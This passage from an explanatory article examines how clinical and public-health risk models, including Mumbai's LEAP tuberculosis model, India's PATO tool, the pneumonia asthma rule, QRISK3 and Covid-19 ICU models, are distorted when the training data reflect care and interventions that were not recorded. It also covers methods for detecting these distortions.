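Killian and colleagues compared LEAP with the existing method, which counts the doses a patient missed in the last week. They set that method's threshold at three missed doses, the strictest setting, and adjusted LEAP to raise the same rate of false alarms. In the quarter of the samples held back for testing, the missed-dose rule identified 204 of the patients who went on to HIGH, and LEAP identified 248, or 21.6% more. If the test set had its proportional share of the 2,437 positive samples, the missed-dose rule identified about a third of the patients who got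 worse, and LEAP about two fifths.

The researchers also counted the missed doses that a worker could have prevented by acting on the alarm before the patient reached HIGH. There were 204 for the rule and 360 for LEAP, a gain of 76.5%. This gain is larger partly because a patient who has already missed three doses usually needs only one more to become HIGH, which leaves about one dose per patient to prevent under the rule. LEAP can raise the alarm after one or two missed doses, when there are more left to prevent. The count assumes that a worker acts on the alarm at once and that the patient then takes every dose.

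These figures come from past data, and the city had not yet deployed the model. They also don't measure the benefit of the screen. Killian and colleagues compared LEAP with a random forest (a simpler machine-learning model) and with the missed-dose rule, but they report no comparison with a model trained on unscreened data. LEAP may have beaten the rule only because it uses more information. Training the same network with and without the screen would at least have shown how many patients changed rank. They would have needed a record of visits or an experiment to find out which ranking was better for planning visits.

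The paper also has a case study in which a health worker can visit only one location a day and must choose which. An intervention counts as successful if the worker reaches the patient on or before the first day the patient would have missed a dose. A version of LEAP trained directly on this planning problem achieved about 15% more successful interventions than ordinary LEAP, even though its discrimination was worse than that of both ordinary LEAP and the missed-dose rule. This shows that the most accurate ranking isn't always the most useful one, although the case study didn't measure whether the visits helped.

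### Where interventions can still affect the data

The screen depends on the assumption that workers didn't visit MEDIUM patients. Killian and colleagues call their proxy conservative, which is true for HIGH patients. Treating every HIGH patient as a possible visit discards many days on which nobody came, but it doesn't bias the labels. However, the proxy misses any visit to a MEDIUM patient. A worker who sees three red days and knows that the patient has started drinking again may well visit before the fourth, and the current guidance allows this.

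If workers often do this for one group of MEDIUM patients, the model can still rank that group below one with lower untreated risk, even though every patient in both groups has passed the screen. The error would not show up in the accuracy results, because the test data passed through the same screen as the training data.

The argument about the label covers only visits made after the prediction, but earlier visits can also affect it. The patient in the table returns to MEDIUM on day 13, five days after the worker came. A sample ending on that day has one missed dose followed by six good ones, which looks like a single lapse. If the visit is still keeping him on his pills the following week, the label is 0 because of the visit. LEAP also uses the running total of missed doses, so it can distinguish him from someone who forgot once. But it then learns how patients with a bad history behave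 after a visit, not how they would behave without one.

Dropping the perfect weeks happens to remove some of these recovering patients. If the sample had started a day later, on day 8, the patient would have had seven good days and the researchers would have left the sample out. Patients who still miss an occasional dose after a visit remain in the data. Removing everyone for several weeks after a HIGH period would exclude more of them, but it would also exclude many of the patients who most need attention.

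The rule about notes also undermines the screen. If a worker visits a patient who has missed five doses and writes a note, the dashboard moves the patient to MEDIUM, and the screen then treats him as unvisited. His level stays at MEDIUM while the note is recent, so he may get the label 0 even if he misses every dose that week. The rule affects too few levels to change the results much, but these are the patients for whom contact is most certain. The log has timestamps, so those weeks would be easy to drop, though Killian and colleagues don't describe doing so.

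Doses entered by hand may have a larger effect, since they make up a third of all dose records. The researchers checked for them only in the first seven days of each sequence. In the next seven days, a worker could phone or visit a patient who had stopped calling, hear that he had taken his pills, and fill in the missing days. Whether or not the new entries were accurate, the patient could stay at MEDIUM because of a contact that the screen was meant to exclude.

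The data include calls and texts by design, so LEAP's scores estimate risk without a home visit but with the usual reminders. The scores can therefore be used to recommend calls and texts only in addition to the usual ones. Killian and colleagues say these extra contacts need careful targeting because repeated contact with the same patient becomes less effective. Automatic texts will presumably continue, but phone calls depend on health workers' time. The average worker in Mumbai has about 25 patients, but some have more than 100, and a busy worker with a ranked list may start skipping calls to the patients at the bottom.

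The screen also limits which patients can get a useful score. LEAP was trained only on MEDIUM patients, on the reasoning that workers already know about the HIGH ones, so it works as an early warning system. It doesn't help a worker with 30 HIGH patients and time for five visits decide whom to see. The screen can't provide that help, because visits may have changed the HIGH patients' outcomes.

### Patients who take their pills but don't call

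Even without any interventions, a patient who misses a call may still have taken the dose. Nearly 15% of the patients with a recorded outcome called on fewer than a quarter of days and still had a favourable result. Killian and colleagues conclude that these patients were taking their pills without bothering to call, which is probably right for most of them. However, a favourable outcome in the register can mean that the patient completed treatment, which doesn't show that he took every dose.

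The dashboard and LEAP make the opposite error for these patients, rating them as high-risk, so workers waste time checking on them. The researchers tried to identify these patients from their first seven days of treatment. The number of missed calls was almost no help, but the number of doses entered by hand worked nearly as well as the machine-learning models. If a worker is already filling in a patient's doses in the first week, the patient will probably never call much and may need another method of monitoring. These patients were also concentrated at certain treatment centres, so a centre's apparent risk depends partly on how its patients and staff use the phone system.

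A randomised trial in India may show more clearly how closely patients' calls match the pills they take. According to ISRCTN's *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment* (2026), a trial registry entry, researchers assigned 1,081 patients to daily toll-free calls, an electronic pillbox or a monthly call when they refill their prescription. Each patient has up to three urine tests for the drug at random times. In the first two groups, staff are meant to phone a patient after three days without a signal and visit the patient's home after seven. If staff follow this fixed rule, it would be a much better proxy for interventions than the Mumbai dashboard. The entry gives October 2026 as the completion date and has no results.

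### Predicting the outcome after six months

Killian and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the first 35 days of calls, whether patients would be cured or complete treatment, or would die, stop treatment or not respond to it. Of the 4,167 patients, 433 had an unfavourable outcome.

They acknowledge that their screen can't remove the effect of interventions from the outcome model. Over several months, virtually every patient would have had repeated in-person contact with a health worker, so there was no group of unvisited patients to train on. The model therefore estimates risk under current care, including all the calls and visits.

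It still predicted much better than counting missed doses. To catch 80% of the unfavourable outcomes, the city would wrongly flag 42% of the patients who were going to do well, compared with 70% under the simpler methods. The researchers estimated that flagging fewer patients would save about 37 million rupees ($525,000) a year in staff costs if Mumbai hired enough workers to support everyone flagged.

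Using such a model to decide where to hire extra workers is reasonable, because existing care continues. Using it to move existing workers between clinics would be riskier, since a clinic's low risk scores may result from frequent visits.

### From one city to four states

*Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale* (Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues, 2022), the next large study in India, predicted treatment outcomes over months, as the unscreened Mumbai model had, but on a far larger scale. It used the 2020 records of 678,952 patients in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal, taken from Nikshay, the national register of tuberculosis patients. The outcome to be predicted was loss to follow-up, defined as at least 30 consecutive days without treatment, and it occurred in about 3% of patients.

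The researchers trained their models on earlier patients and tested them on 325,190 who began treatment in the second half of the year. Health officials had told them that staff can give extra attention to roughly 20% of patients, so they measured what share of the patients later lost to follow-up had risk scores in the top fifth. The best model placed 61.8% of these patients in the top fifth, compared with about a third for the best existing rule of thumb, which combined factors such as age, alcohol use and drug resistance.

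Kulkarni and colleagues cite the Mumbai study but do not correct for past interventions. They mention that periodic home visits are a core duty of India's tuberculosis staff, who can't monitor everyone with the same intensity. The patients in their data had therefore received different amounts of follow-up, and the model learned from the resulting outcomes. The Mumbai screen would not have helped, since it depends on daily data and a one-week prediction.

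Some of the model's most important features are signs that a patient is getting help. The most important was whether the register included the patient's bank details. Scrambling this field lowered the share of lost patients in the top fifth by about 10 percentage points, far more than any other field. Patients with bank details are more likely to receive a monthly government payment for food during treatment, and Kulkarni and colleagues say that this support makes them less likely to drop out. That may well be true, but patients with a bank account and the right documents may also be better off to begin with, and a clinic that enters the details promptly may be better at following patients up. The model can work whichever explanation is true, but a decision about the payments would depend on the answer.

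The ten most important features also included whether a treatment supervisor had visited the patient's home to check the family for tuberculosis, which the register does record. This feature made only a small difference to the predictions, and later visits to encourage treatment are not among the leading features.

The treatment centre, local tuberculosis unit and district were also important predictors. They could reflect poverty, distance and how hard local staff work to keep patients in treatment. With a single national threshold, the model flagged about 25% of patients in Uttar Pradesh and 11% in West Bengal. If West Bengal lost fewer patients because its staff followed up better, this allocation would have penalised them for it. The researchers preferred to flag the top 20% in each district, mainly for practical reasons, which also limits how much attention can shift between districts.

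A group that receives extra care can still look high-risk in the records. Patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis have a separate programme with more intensive care, yet 8.9% of them dropped out in the test data, compared with 2.7% of other patients. The model ranked them as high-risk and flagged 92% of those who later dropped out. Evidently, the extra care did not reduce dropout enough to offset their higher underlying risk.

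Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that their model could save 5,587 patients from being lost to follow-up over six months, compared with 2,974 for the best rule and 1,808 for choosing at random. Each figure is the number of patients the method would flag correctly, so the estimate assumes that intensive care always works. About 91% of the patients flagged by the model would not have dropped out even without intensive care.

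The plan for using the scores is safer than the way the model was trained. Staff were to give all patients standard care and high-risk patients extra care, without denying anyone help they would otherwise have had. If clinics follow that plan, they use the scores to add care, which is the purpose that predictions of risk under current care are suited to. But the plan is hard to follow with a fixed number of staff, because the extra time for flagged patients would most likely come from time spent on patients with low scores.

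### Deployment since 2023

India later used a model of this kind. The Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Wadhwani AI), where most of the 2022 team worked, is the official AI partner of the national tuberculosis programme. Its tool, now called Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes (PATO), estimates at the start of treatment whether a patient will drop out or die. BioSpectrum India's *Wadhwani Institute deploys AI solution for TB treatment at govt health facilities* (2023) reported the tool's launch in the state of Haryana in April 2023. By March 2026, PATO had identified 18,591 high-risk patients there, according to ThePrint's *Haryana uses AI to speed up TB elimination* (2026).

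Sivasubramanian and Raval (2025), both of Wadhwani AI, describe the risk models in *Artificial Intelligence–augmented public health interventions in India*. The developers trained the models on data from about 600,000 patients in the national register. Health workers see the results in an app, and each local unit can adjust the threshold for "high risk" to its number of staff. Sivasubramanian and Raval discuss the checks for bias by gender, age and location, but not how earlier visits and calls affected the training data.

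Wadhwani AI says that by July 2025 the tool had flagged nearly 35,000 high-risk patients and prompted over 22,000 interventions, and that patients who received follow-up had 20% fewer adverse outcomes. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Measures taken by the government to use AI*, published in March 2025, reports a 27% decline in adverse outcomes since deployment. Neither source specifies a comparison group or explains how its figure was calculated.

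The 20% could appear even if follow-up had no effect. Suppose the comparison is with flagged patients who got no follow-up. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 10 die before anyone can contact them, and 10% of the remaining 990 later have a bad outcome. Workers follow up 600 of the 990, and 60 of those patients (10%) have a bad outcome. The 400 without follow-up include the 10 early deaths and 39 later bad outcomes, a rate of about 12%. The rate is almost a fifth lower among patients who received follow-up only because they had to survive long enough to receive it. This is a realistic concern in tuberculosis, where nearly 70% of deaths occur early, according to Newswav's *TB death prediction calculator developed for early hospitalisation of high-risk patients*.

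The 27% seems to be a comparison over time, so other improvements may account for part of it. Open Magazine's *India’s TB Mortality Fell 38%. How Far Is It From Ending TB?* (2026) reports that estimated deaths from tuberculosis in India fell by 38% between 2015 and 2025. That averages nearly 5% a year, or about 9% over two years, well short of 27%. However, the national estimate covers deaths, while the ministry's 27% covers adverse outcomes among patients in treatment.

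Repetition has since given the 27% figure more authority. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the decline followed "nationwide deployment" and cites the ministry's release from the year before. But the developers' page, with data from four months after the ministry's release, lists only 15 or 16 states and territories.

Even a real decline would not show that the model picks the right patients, because extra calls and visits probably help many of the people who receive them, however staff choose those people. To judge the model, the programme would have to compare visits to patients the model selected with the same number of visits to patients health workers selected. It would also have to count the outcomes of patients with low scores, who may have received less attention than before.

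The app has improved the record of interventions. Wadhwani AI's *How AI is helping health workers bridge the follow up gap* counts more than 16,000 phone calls and visits to patients by May 2024, when the app was in use in ten states. But the app directs workers to flagged patients, so help given to others may still go unrecorded. Some health workers also have no phone or laptop for work. Rabina, a tuberculosis health visitor in Chandigarh, finds the app helpful but keeps her own list of high-risk patients in a notebook, where she marks off each follow-up.

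## The same error in hospitals and general practice

More than twenty years before the Mumbai study, pneumonia researchers found a similar error in hospital data. They wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would save money and spare them the risks of a hospital stay. One of their models predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor.

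### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that had data on 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The records came from a 1989 database covering 78 hospitals, according to *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues). The 46 features recorded for each patient included age, earlier illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings, but no treatments.

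Neural networks were the most accurate models. They beat logistic regression, a simpler standard method, by only about 0.02 in discrimination on these data, but by much more on another pneumonia dataset (0.86 against 0.77). The team also tried a less accurate program that learns rules people can read. One of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending them home. The team decided the networks were too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see and change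 the weight it gave to asthma.

Their caution seems justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used the same data to train a new type of model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. It learned the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. The rule-learning program had missed these additional patterns, so the team in the 1990s would not have known to correct them.

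Accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight models on 4,352 patients held out of training. To estimate how well each model could help a doctor choose between hospital and home, it measured how often the model was wrong about patients it predicted would survive. But all of these patients had been in hospital. If a patient survived because of hospital care, the test counted a prediction of survival as correct, even though a doctor might use the same prediction to send a similar patient home.

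The data therefore lacked information about two kinds of care. The first was hospital admission. It was recorded, but every patient was admitted, so the data could not show what would have happened without it. For that, developers would have needed records of patients treated at home. The second was any extra care that asthma patients received. Hospitals normally record intensive care stays, so developers could probably have added that information. They would have had more trouble finding out how soon a patient sought help or how closely nurses watched the patient.

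### Why asthma patients died less often

The usual explanation is intensive care. Caruana and colleagues say that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below that of other patients. Caruana's account two years later is more tentative. When the team showed doctors the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They supposed that most asthma patients had been admitted immediately, possibly to intensive care, and that people with asthma notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Neither account gives the share of asthma patients who went to intensive care.

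The explanation matters because some versions of it make the low score more dangerous than others.

| Why asthma patients in the data died less often | What follows if doctors use the low score to send a patient home |
|---|---|
| They received more intensive care in hospital | The patient loses the care that made the score low |
| They sought help sooner | The patient loses this advantage if staying at home delays treatment |
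| Doctors admitted them with milder pneumonia | The score may be about right for a mild case but too low for a severe one |
| Asthma, or the medicine for it, protects against severe infection | The protection continues at home |

Later studies have often found the same pattern. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 people with asthma and 203,603 without it who were in American hospitals in 2012 with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for factors such as age, income and other illnesses, the patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital.

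However, those patients also had 20% lower odds of admission to intensive care, with a margin of error from 1% to 36%. This makes it hard to attribute their survival to intensive care, at least in 2012. Better care on ordinary wards or earlier treatment could still explain it, and earlier treatment could itself have kept patients out of intensive care.

Zein and Erzurum suspect a biological cause. Asthma involves a chronically active immune response, which may help the body clear bacteria faster. In support of this, they found lower risks within each of the three types of infection, including urinary infections, where a habit of watching one's breathing would not help much. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) reports a similar reduction in patients with other atopic (allergic) conditions, such as eczema and hay fever. Doctors are unlikely to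 send someone to intensive care sooner because they have hay fever. But hospital discharge data can't show that the immune system is responsible, and people with any long-term condition may be in closer contact with a doctor.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers only patients who were already in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Access to intensive care can't directly explain the difference, since all of the patients were already there. But doctors may have admitted asthma patients at an earlier stage of illness, and these percentages are not adjusted for age or severity.

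Some evidence suggests that asthma patients with pneumonia arrive at hospital less ill than other pneumonia patients. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, 139 of whom had asthma. The asthma patients were nine years younger on average, smoked less and had less severe pneumonia on admission. They were also more likely to have taken antibiotics (32% against 24%), which is consistent with earlier treatment. Their death rate was similar to that of other patients, so the study doesn't reproduce the apparent protective effect of asthma, but 139 patients are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

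Differences in who is admitted to hospital could also produce the pattern, without any difference in care. *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* tracked 7,284 people, of whom 119 were hospitalized with pneumonia over about ten years. Asthma was more common among these patients (21.8%) than among the rest (7.8%). If asthma is enough to put a fairly healthy person in hospital with pneumonia, then patients without asthma are more likely to be there for some other reason, such as frailty, that also makes them more likely to die.

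Van Geloven and colleagues describe this kind of selection in heart patients, among whom obesity seems to lower the risk of death. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so the disease is more likely to have a different cause in patients who are not obese, such as their genes, and that cause may be more dangerous. The association is not a reason to advise heart patients to gain weight. The pneumonia models would have corrected for part of the selection, because their 46 features included age, cancer and many signs of severity, but not for frailty that those features didn't capture.

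Research on Covid-19 gives some support to the original explanation. In a cohort summarised by Johns Hopkins, hospital patients with asthma were more likely to receive oxygen, ventilation and critical care than patients with no respiratory disease. Those who used inhaled steroids for their asthma had a 14% lower rate of death. But in a Yale study of 8,395 Covid-19 admissions, reported in Respiratory Therapy, asthma patients had lower organ failure scores as well as lower odds of death, so they may simply have been less ill.

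Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, shows the same pattern as asthma. *Association of obstructive sleep apnea with outcomes in hospitalized patients with pneumonia* covers 4.9 million American hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. Patients with sleep apnoea had more additional illnesses than other patients, but 3.3% of them died in hospital, compared with 4.8% of the others. A model trained on these records would probably treat sleep apnoea as protective.

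The lower death rate is probably real, but intensive care is at most part of the reason. Caruana and colleagues state that asthma patients "have much higher risk (if not hospitalized)". That is a reasonable medical judgement, but their data could not support it because the dataset contained nobody treated at home. For the same reason, the team was right not to use the low score to keep asthma patients out of hospital, whichever explanation for the lower death rate is correct.

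The low score is still the right one for decisions that don't change patients' care. Caruana gives the example of an insurer estimating how much money to set aside for their future care.

### Statins and blood pressure drugs

In general practice, the missing treatment is often a drug that patients take for years. QRISK3's estimates of ten-year cardiovascular risk include the benefit of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) that people started during follow-up, but a doctor deciding whether to offer a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it.

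The error in any one score may be small, but it can still change a decision. Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 10.8%, 40% of them start a statin soon after the prediction, and the drug cuts their risk by a quarter. The group's observed risk is then 9.7%. If the threshold for offering statins is 10%, a doctor who follows the score will not offer them to anyone in the group, although everyone would qualify on untreated risk.

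Analysts can correct for this with prescription data, and other researchers have since published a method for predicting cardiovascular risk that accounts for statins started later. It would be harder to correct for a conversation in which the doctor persuades a patient to stop smoking or exercise more. If the doctor doesn't record the conversation, some of the gap between observed and untreated risk will remain after the correction for statins.

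PREDICT, the New Zealand model, includes treatment but has a different problem. Its predicted risk for the 75-year-old woman described earlier is 15% if she takes blood pressure medication and 11% if she doesn't. One likely reason is that the model leaves out earlier diagnoses of hypertension.

A second possible reason is that the woman's systolic blood pressure stays at 120 in the model when someone changes the medication entry to "no". That reading is normal, presumably with the help of the medication. The 11% therefore describes a woman who has normal blood pressure without any drugs, and who is probably healthier. If the real woman stopped taking her medication, her blood pressure would probably rise and she would lose the drug's benefit.

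Training a model only on people who don't take the medication would not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues say such a model would again estimate her risk at about 11%, because it would have learned from relatively healthy people. Excluding people who start the drug later would add another bias, because the developers would choose patients based on what happened after the prediction.

The remedy for PREDICT is to record why people take the medication. A developer could add past hypertension diagnoses and blood pressure readings from before treatment, and use a method designed to estimate the drug's effect. For QRISK3, the first step is to use the prescriptions that the developers ignored, but the reasons for those prescriptions matter too. Doctors give statins to people they consider high-risk, so dropping everyone who started one would leave a healthier group and again produce scores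 that are too low.

### How often developers account for treatment

Like most cardiovascular models, QRISK3 ignores treatment during follow-up. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* reviewed 302 articles published up to June 2013 that developed or tested such models. Of these, 91 (30%) gave no information about relevant treatments. Only three (1%) reported changes in medication during follow-up, and two reported lifestyle interventions, such as stop-smoking programmes.

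Of the 124 articles that developed a new model, 54 used treatment as a predictor, as PREDICT does. None modelled changes in treatment during follow-up. Twenty excluded treated patients, and 23 counted a treatment, such as heart surgery, as one of the bad outcomes to predict. The share of articles that mentioned treatment rose from 56% of those published up to 2008 to 83% of those from 2009 onwards. But most of this reporting concerned treatment at the start of a study, which does little to show how later treatment affected the outcomes.

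In some fields the data contain only treated patients, as in the pneumonia project. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from treated patients, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start the treatment. Such a model can estimate a patient's chances on the machine only if new patients resemble those whom doctors selected before, and it has no data on what happens to patients without the machine.

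Developers of Covid-19 models made similar mistakes a few years later. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues reviewed 33 models published by early May 2020 in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022). In 21 of the papers (64%), the developers recommended using the model to decide on treatment, but their analysis did not support this use. Twelve of those 21 papers never mentioned treatments given after the prediction. Another seven papers were unclear about which risk they were estimating. None of the 33 estimated the risk without a treatment.

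To show how much the choice matters, Prosepe and colleagues fitted four models to the records of 22,251 Covid-19 patients in Dutch hospitals. The models differed only in how they handled intensive care. This table gives each model's 28-day estimate for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, admitted during the second wave.

| How the model handles intensive care | What the estimate means | Estimate |
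|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Risk of death under current care | 40% |
| Counts admission to intensive care as a bad outcome | Risk of death or intensive care | 46% |
| Counts only deaths before intensive care | Risk of death on the ward | 33% |
| Estimates the risk if nobody went to intensive care | Untreated risk of death | 39% |

The last figure is almost certainly too low. If intensive care saves lives, the risk without it should be higher than the 40% under current care. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the error to confounding by indication. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, and the dataset lacked the breathing rates and oxygen levels that would have helped identify them. As a result, the model made intensive care look useless or slightly harmful. The intervention was fully recorded, but the main reasons for it weren't, and the estimate of untreated risk was still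 wrong.

Counting intensive care as a bad outcome caused a different problem by changing the ranking of patients. Patients under 70 scored higher than in the other models, and older patients scored relatively lower, because younger patients were likely to go to intensive care but not to die. A hospital that used these scores to allocate beds would tend to prioritize the kinds of patients who had received beds before, whether or not they were in the most danger.

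### Warning signs in pregnancy

Obstetricians call this problem the treatment paradox. Pre-eclampsia, a condition that causes high blood pressure in pregnancy, can lead to seizures, stroke and death. When a woman has very high blood pressure, staff respond quickly with drugs to lower it, magnesium sulphate to prevent seizures and, if necessary, early delivery. If treatment works, few of these women will have a seizure or stroke or die, even though very high blood pressure is the clearest warning sign of those outcomes. A model trained on their records may then give blood pressure too little weight.

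Suppose 10% of women with severe high blood pressure and 4% of those with moderately high blood pressure would have a serious complication without treatment. Staff treat every woman in the severe group, which cuts her risk by 70%, and only monitor the others. The observed risks are 3% and 4%, so the severe group looks safer.

Maternity hospitals mostly record these interventions. The notes include the date of delivery and usually the drugs. A developer who left them out can put them back in, but this may not be enough if staff treat every woman with severe high blood pressure. There would then be no untreated women for comparison, so even a perfect record couldn't show what the women's risk would have been without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend defining a model's target population as patients for whom all the treatment options are possible. No doctor would consider leaving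 these women untreated, so an estimate of their untreated risk would have little use in choosing their care. A model could still help with decisions on which practice varies, such as how soon to deliver the baby. The danger is that someone will use its low scores to decide which women need less monitoring.

### Models trained on whole health records

Adding more of the record to a model provides more information about treatment but doesn't by itself change which risk the model estimates. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They used the records of 195,901 patients at a large hospital, with 3,956 features for each, including the drugs they had received. Large doses of several cancer drugs raised a patient's risk score. Patients who need aggressive chemotherapy are often very ill, so the drugs were not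 necessarily causing the readmissions.

A few recent outpatient visits raised the risk score, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, and Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk to this regular care. These patients' low scores therefore apply only if the visits continue, and a manager could not use them to justify offering fewer visits.

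Developers have since trained much larger models on whole health records. In a common design, each patient's record is a sequence of entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and the model learns to predict the next entry from the earlier ones. To estimate someone's risk, the model can generate many possible continuations of the record and count how many include the outcome, such as a heart attack. The continuations also include the kinds of treatment that similar patients received. Unless the developers have corrected for this, the estimate is the risk under the care that patients received at the places and in the years covered by the training data.

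Using such a model to compare treatments has the same flaw as switching the medication entry in PREDICT. A doctor could add a statin prescription to a patient's record, generate new continuations and check whether heart attacks become less frequent, but the model's predictions reflect which patients receive statins as well as what happens to them afterwards. A fuller record makes the flaw easier to correct because it is more likely to include the diagnosis or test result that led to the prescription. It helps much less with the nurse's unlogged phone call, which has no entry for the doctor to add or remove.

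## How to tell that unrecorded care has shaped a model

Developers usually test a risk model on patients they held back from training. Those patients received the same care as the training patients, so the model will seem accurate. Testing on later patients doesn't help if staff kept the same habits. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, used records of 41,935 discharges from one hospital to develop a model of readmission within 30 days and test it on patients from a later period. Such a test can show that a model has gone out of date, but not that patients with low scores would be safe without any extra follow-up they received in both periods. Po and colleagues warn that a risk ranking doesn't identify which patients will benefit from a particular intervention.

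### A correct model that fails its test

The usual tests can also make a correct model look wrong, as the example of groups A and B showed. Pajouheshnia and colleagues measured this effect on calibration in the simulations described earlier. When the test patients went untreated, the number of bad outcomes matched the model's predictions. When half of them, mainly those at higher risk, received the treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome, only 76% of the predicted number occurred (about 15% of patients had one, compared with an average prediction of about 20%). The correct model therefore seemed to overestimate risk by about a third, and the mismatch was worst for high-risk patients.

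A developer might respond by recalibrating the model, lowering its predictions until their average matches the new data. Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against this. Recalibration would move the average prediction from untreated risk to risk under current care, and the developer would probably record the change as an improvement.

If the data show who was treated, a better option is to test the model only on untreated patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. In the main simulation, this restored the match between predicted and observed outcomes. It worked badly when staff treated 95% of patients above a risk of 18%, because hardly any untreated high-risk patients remained. It also failed when staff chose patients using a strong risk factor that was missing from the data. In that case, the untreated patients had only 38% of the predicted outcomes, and the correct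 model looked worse after the adjustment than before it.

When an intervention is unrecorded, developers can't tell which patients to exclude. A mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes is still a useful clue. If a model developed on untreated patients predicts more bad outcomes than occur somewhere else, mostly among high-risk patients, staff there may be preventing some of them. But the new patients may also be healthier in ways the data don't capture, or the developers may have fitted the model too closely to its original data.

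### Searching risk curves for jumps and dips

Most developers have no model of untreated risk to compare with. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, look for signs of treatment in the shape of an ordinary model. Their reasoning is that untreated risk usually changes gradually as a blood test gets worse. If doctors start an effective treatment at a round number, risk may drop suddenly at that number. The method has four steps:

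1. Fit an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature. The model adds up the heights of a patient's curves to get the log-odds of death, a rescaled form of the risk. The curves are made from many small decision trees, so they can contain sudden steps that a smoother model would blur.
2. Repeat the fitting on 100 random resamples of the data, to get a margin of error for each curve.
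3. Test each step in a curve by replacing it with a straight line between the neighbouring points. If the recorded deaths fit the stepped curve much better than the straight line, the jump is probably real.
4. Find the points where a curve changes direction. Ignore valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with danger on both sides. Flag peaks, where risk rises and then falls as the measurement gets worse.

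In simulations, a treatment threshold that doctors followed strictly produced a jump, and one they followed loosely produced a peak.

Lengerich and colleagues first examined the pneumonia data that had produced the asthma rule. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen are waste products that build up when the kidneys fail. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL were more likely to survive, even though that level indicates advanced kidney disease. The risk curve for blood urea nitrogen rose steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then levelled off. The bend at 40 was sharper for men than for women, which the researchers take as a sign that doctors applied a threshold more strictly to men.

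They then compared three versions of MIMIC, a set of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Together, the versions span about three decades. The latest, MIMIC-IV, supplied 76,540 hospital stays. It also records treatments, so the researchers could plot how often patients at each level of a blood test received a given treatment.

| Blood test | Shape of the risk curve | Treatments in MIMIC-IV |
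|---|---|---|
| Sodium | Risk rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150, in all three versions | Water and electrolyte replacement becomes more common |
| Creatinine | Risk is highest at 3–5 mg/dL and falls sharply at higher levels in the latest version | Continuous dialysis becomes more common at 3 and again at 6 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | In the oldest version, risk rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then levels off; later versions show a much smaller rise | No comparison reported |

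Patients with sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range, after adjustment for the other features. Lengerich and colleagues point out that any accurate model trained on these records will have learned this pattern.

The treatment records make this explanation more plausible for both sodium and creatinine, but they don't prove it. The match for creatinine is loose, since dialysis first becomes more common at the start of the range where risk is highest. The mix of patients could also explain the creatinine curve. A very high creatinine level can be normal for someone on long-term dialysis but is an emergency in someone whose kidneys were working a week earlier. If many patients with the highest readings were on long-term dialysis, risk could fall at that end of the curve without any special care in the intensive care unit.

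Lengerich and colleagues add that some apparent jumps may occur because few patients have extreme values, although the resampling helps to identify these. A developer therefore has to treat a dip as a reason to investigate. If the suspected intervention is an unlogged phone call, the developer has no treatment curve to compare with the dip.

The absence of a dip is even less informative. Suppose untreated risk rises steadily from 10% to 50% across a range of test results, while the share of patients treated rises steadily from 0% to 80%. If treatment halves the risk, the observed risk rises from 10% at the healthy end to 24% in the middle and 30% at the dangerous end. This curve has no jump or peak, yet it understates the untreated risk of the sickest patients by 20 percentage points. For the same reason, the flatter curve for blood urea nitrogen is ambiguous. Lengerich and colleagues attribute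 it to better care. They may be right, but a model trained on the newer data would then contain less information about how dangerous a high reading is without that care.

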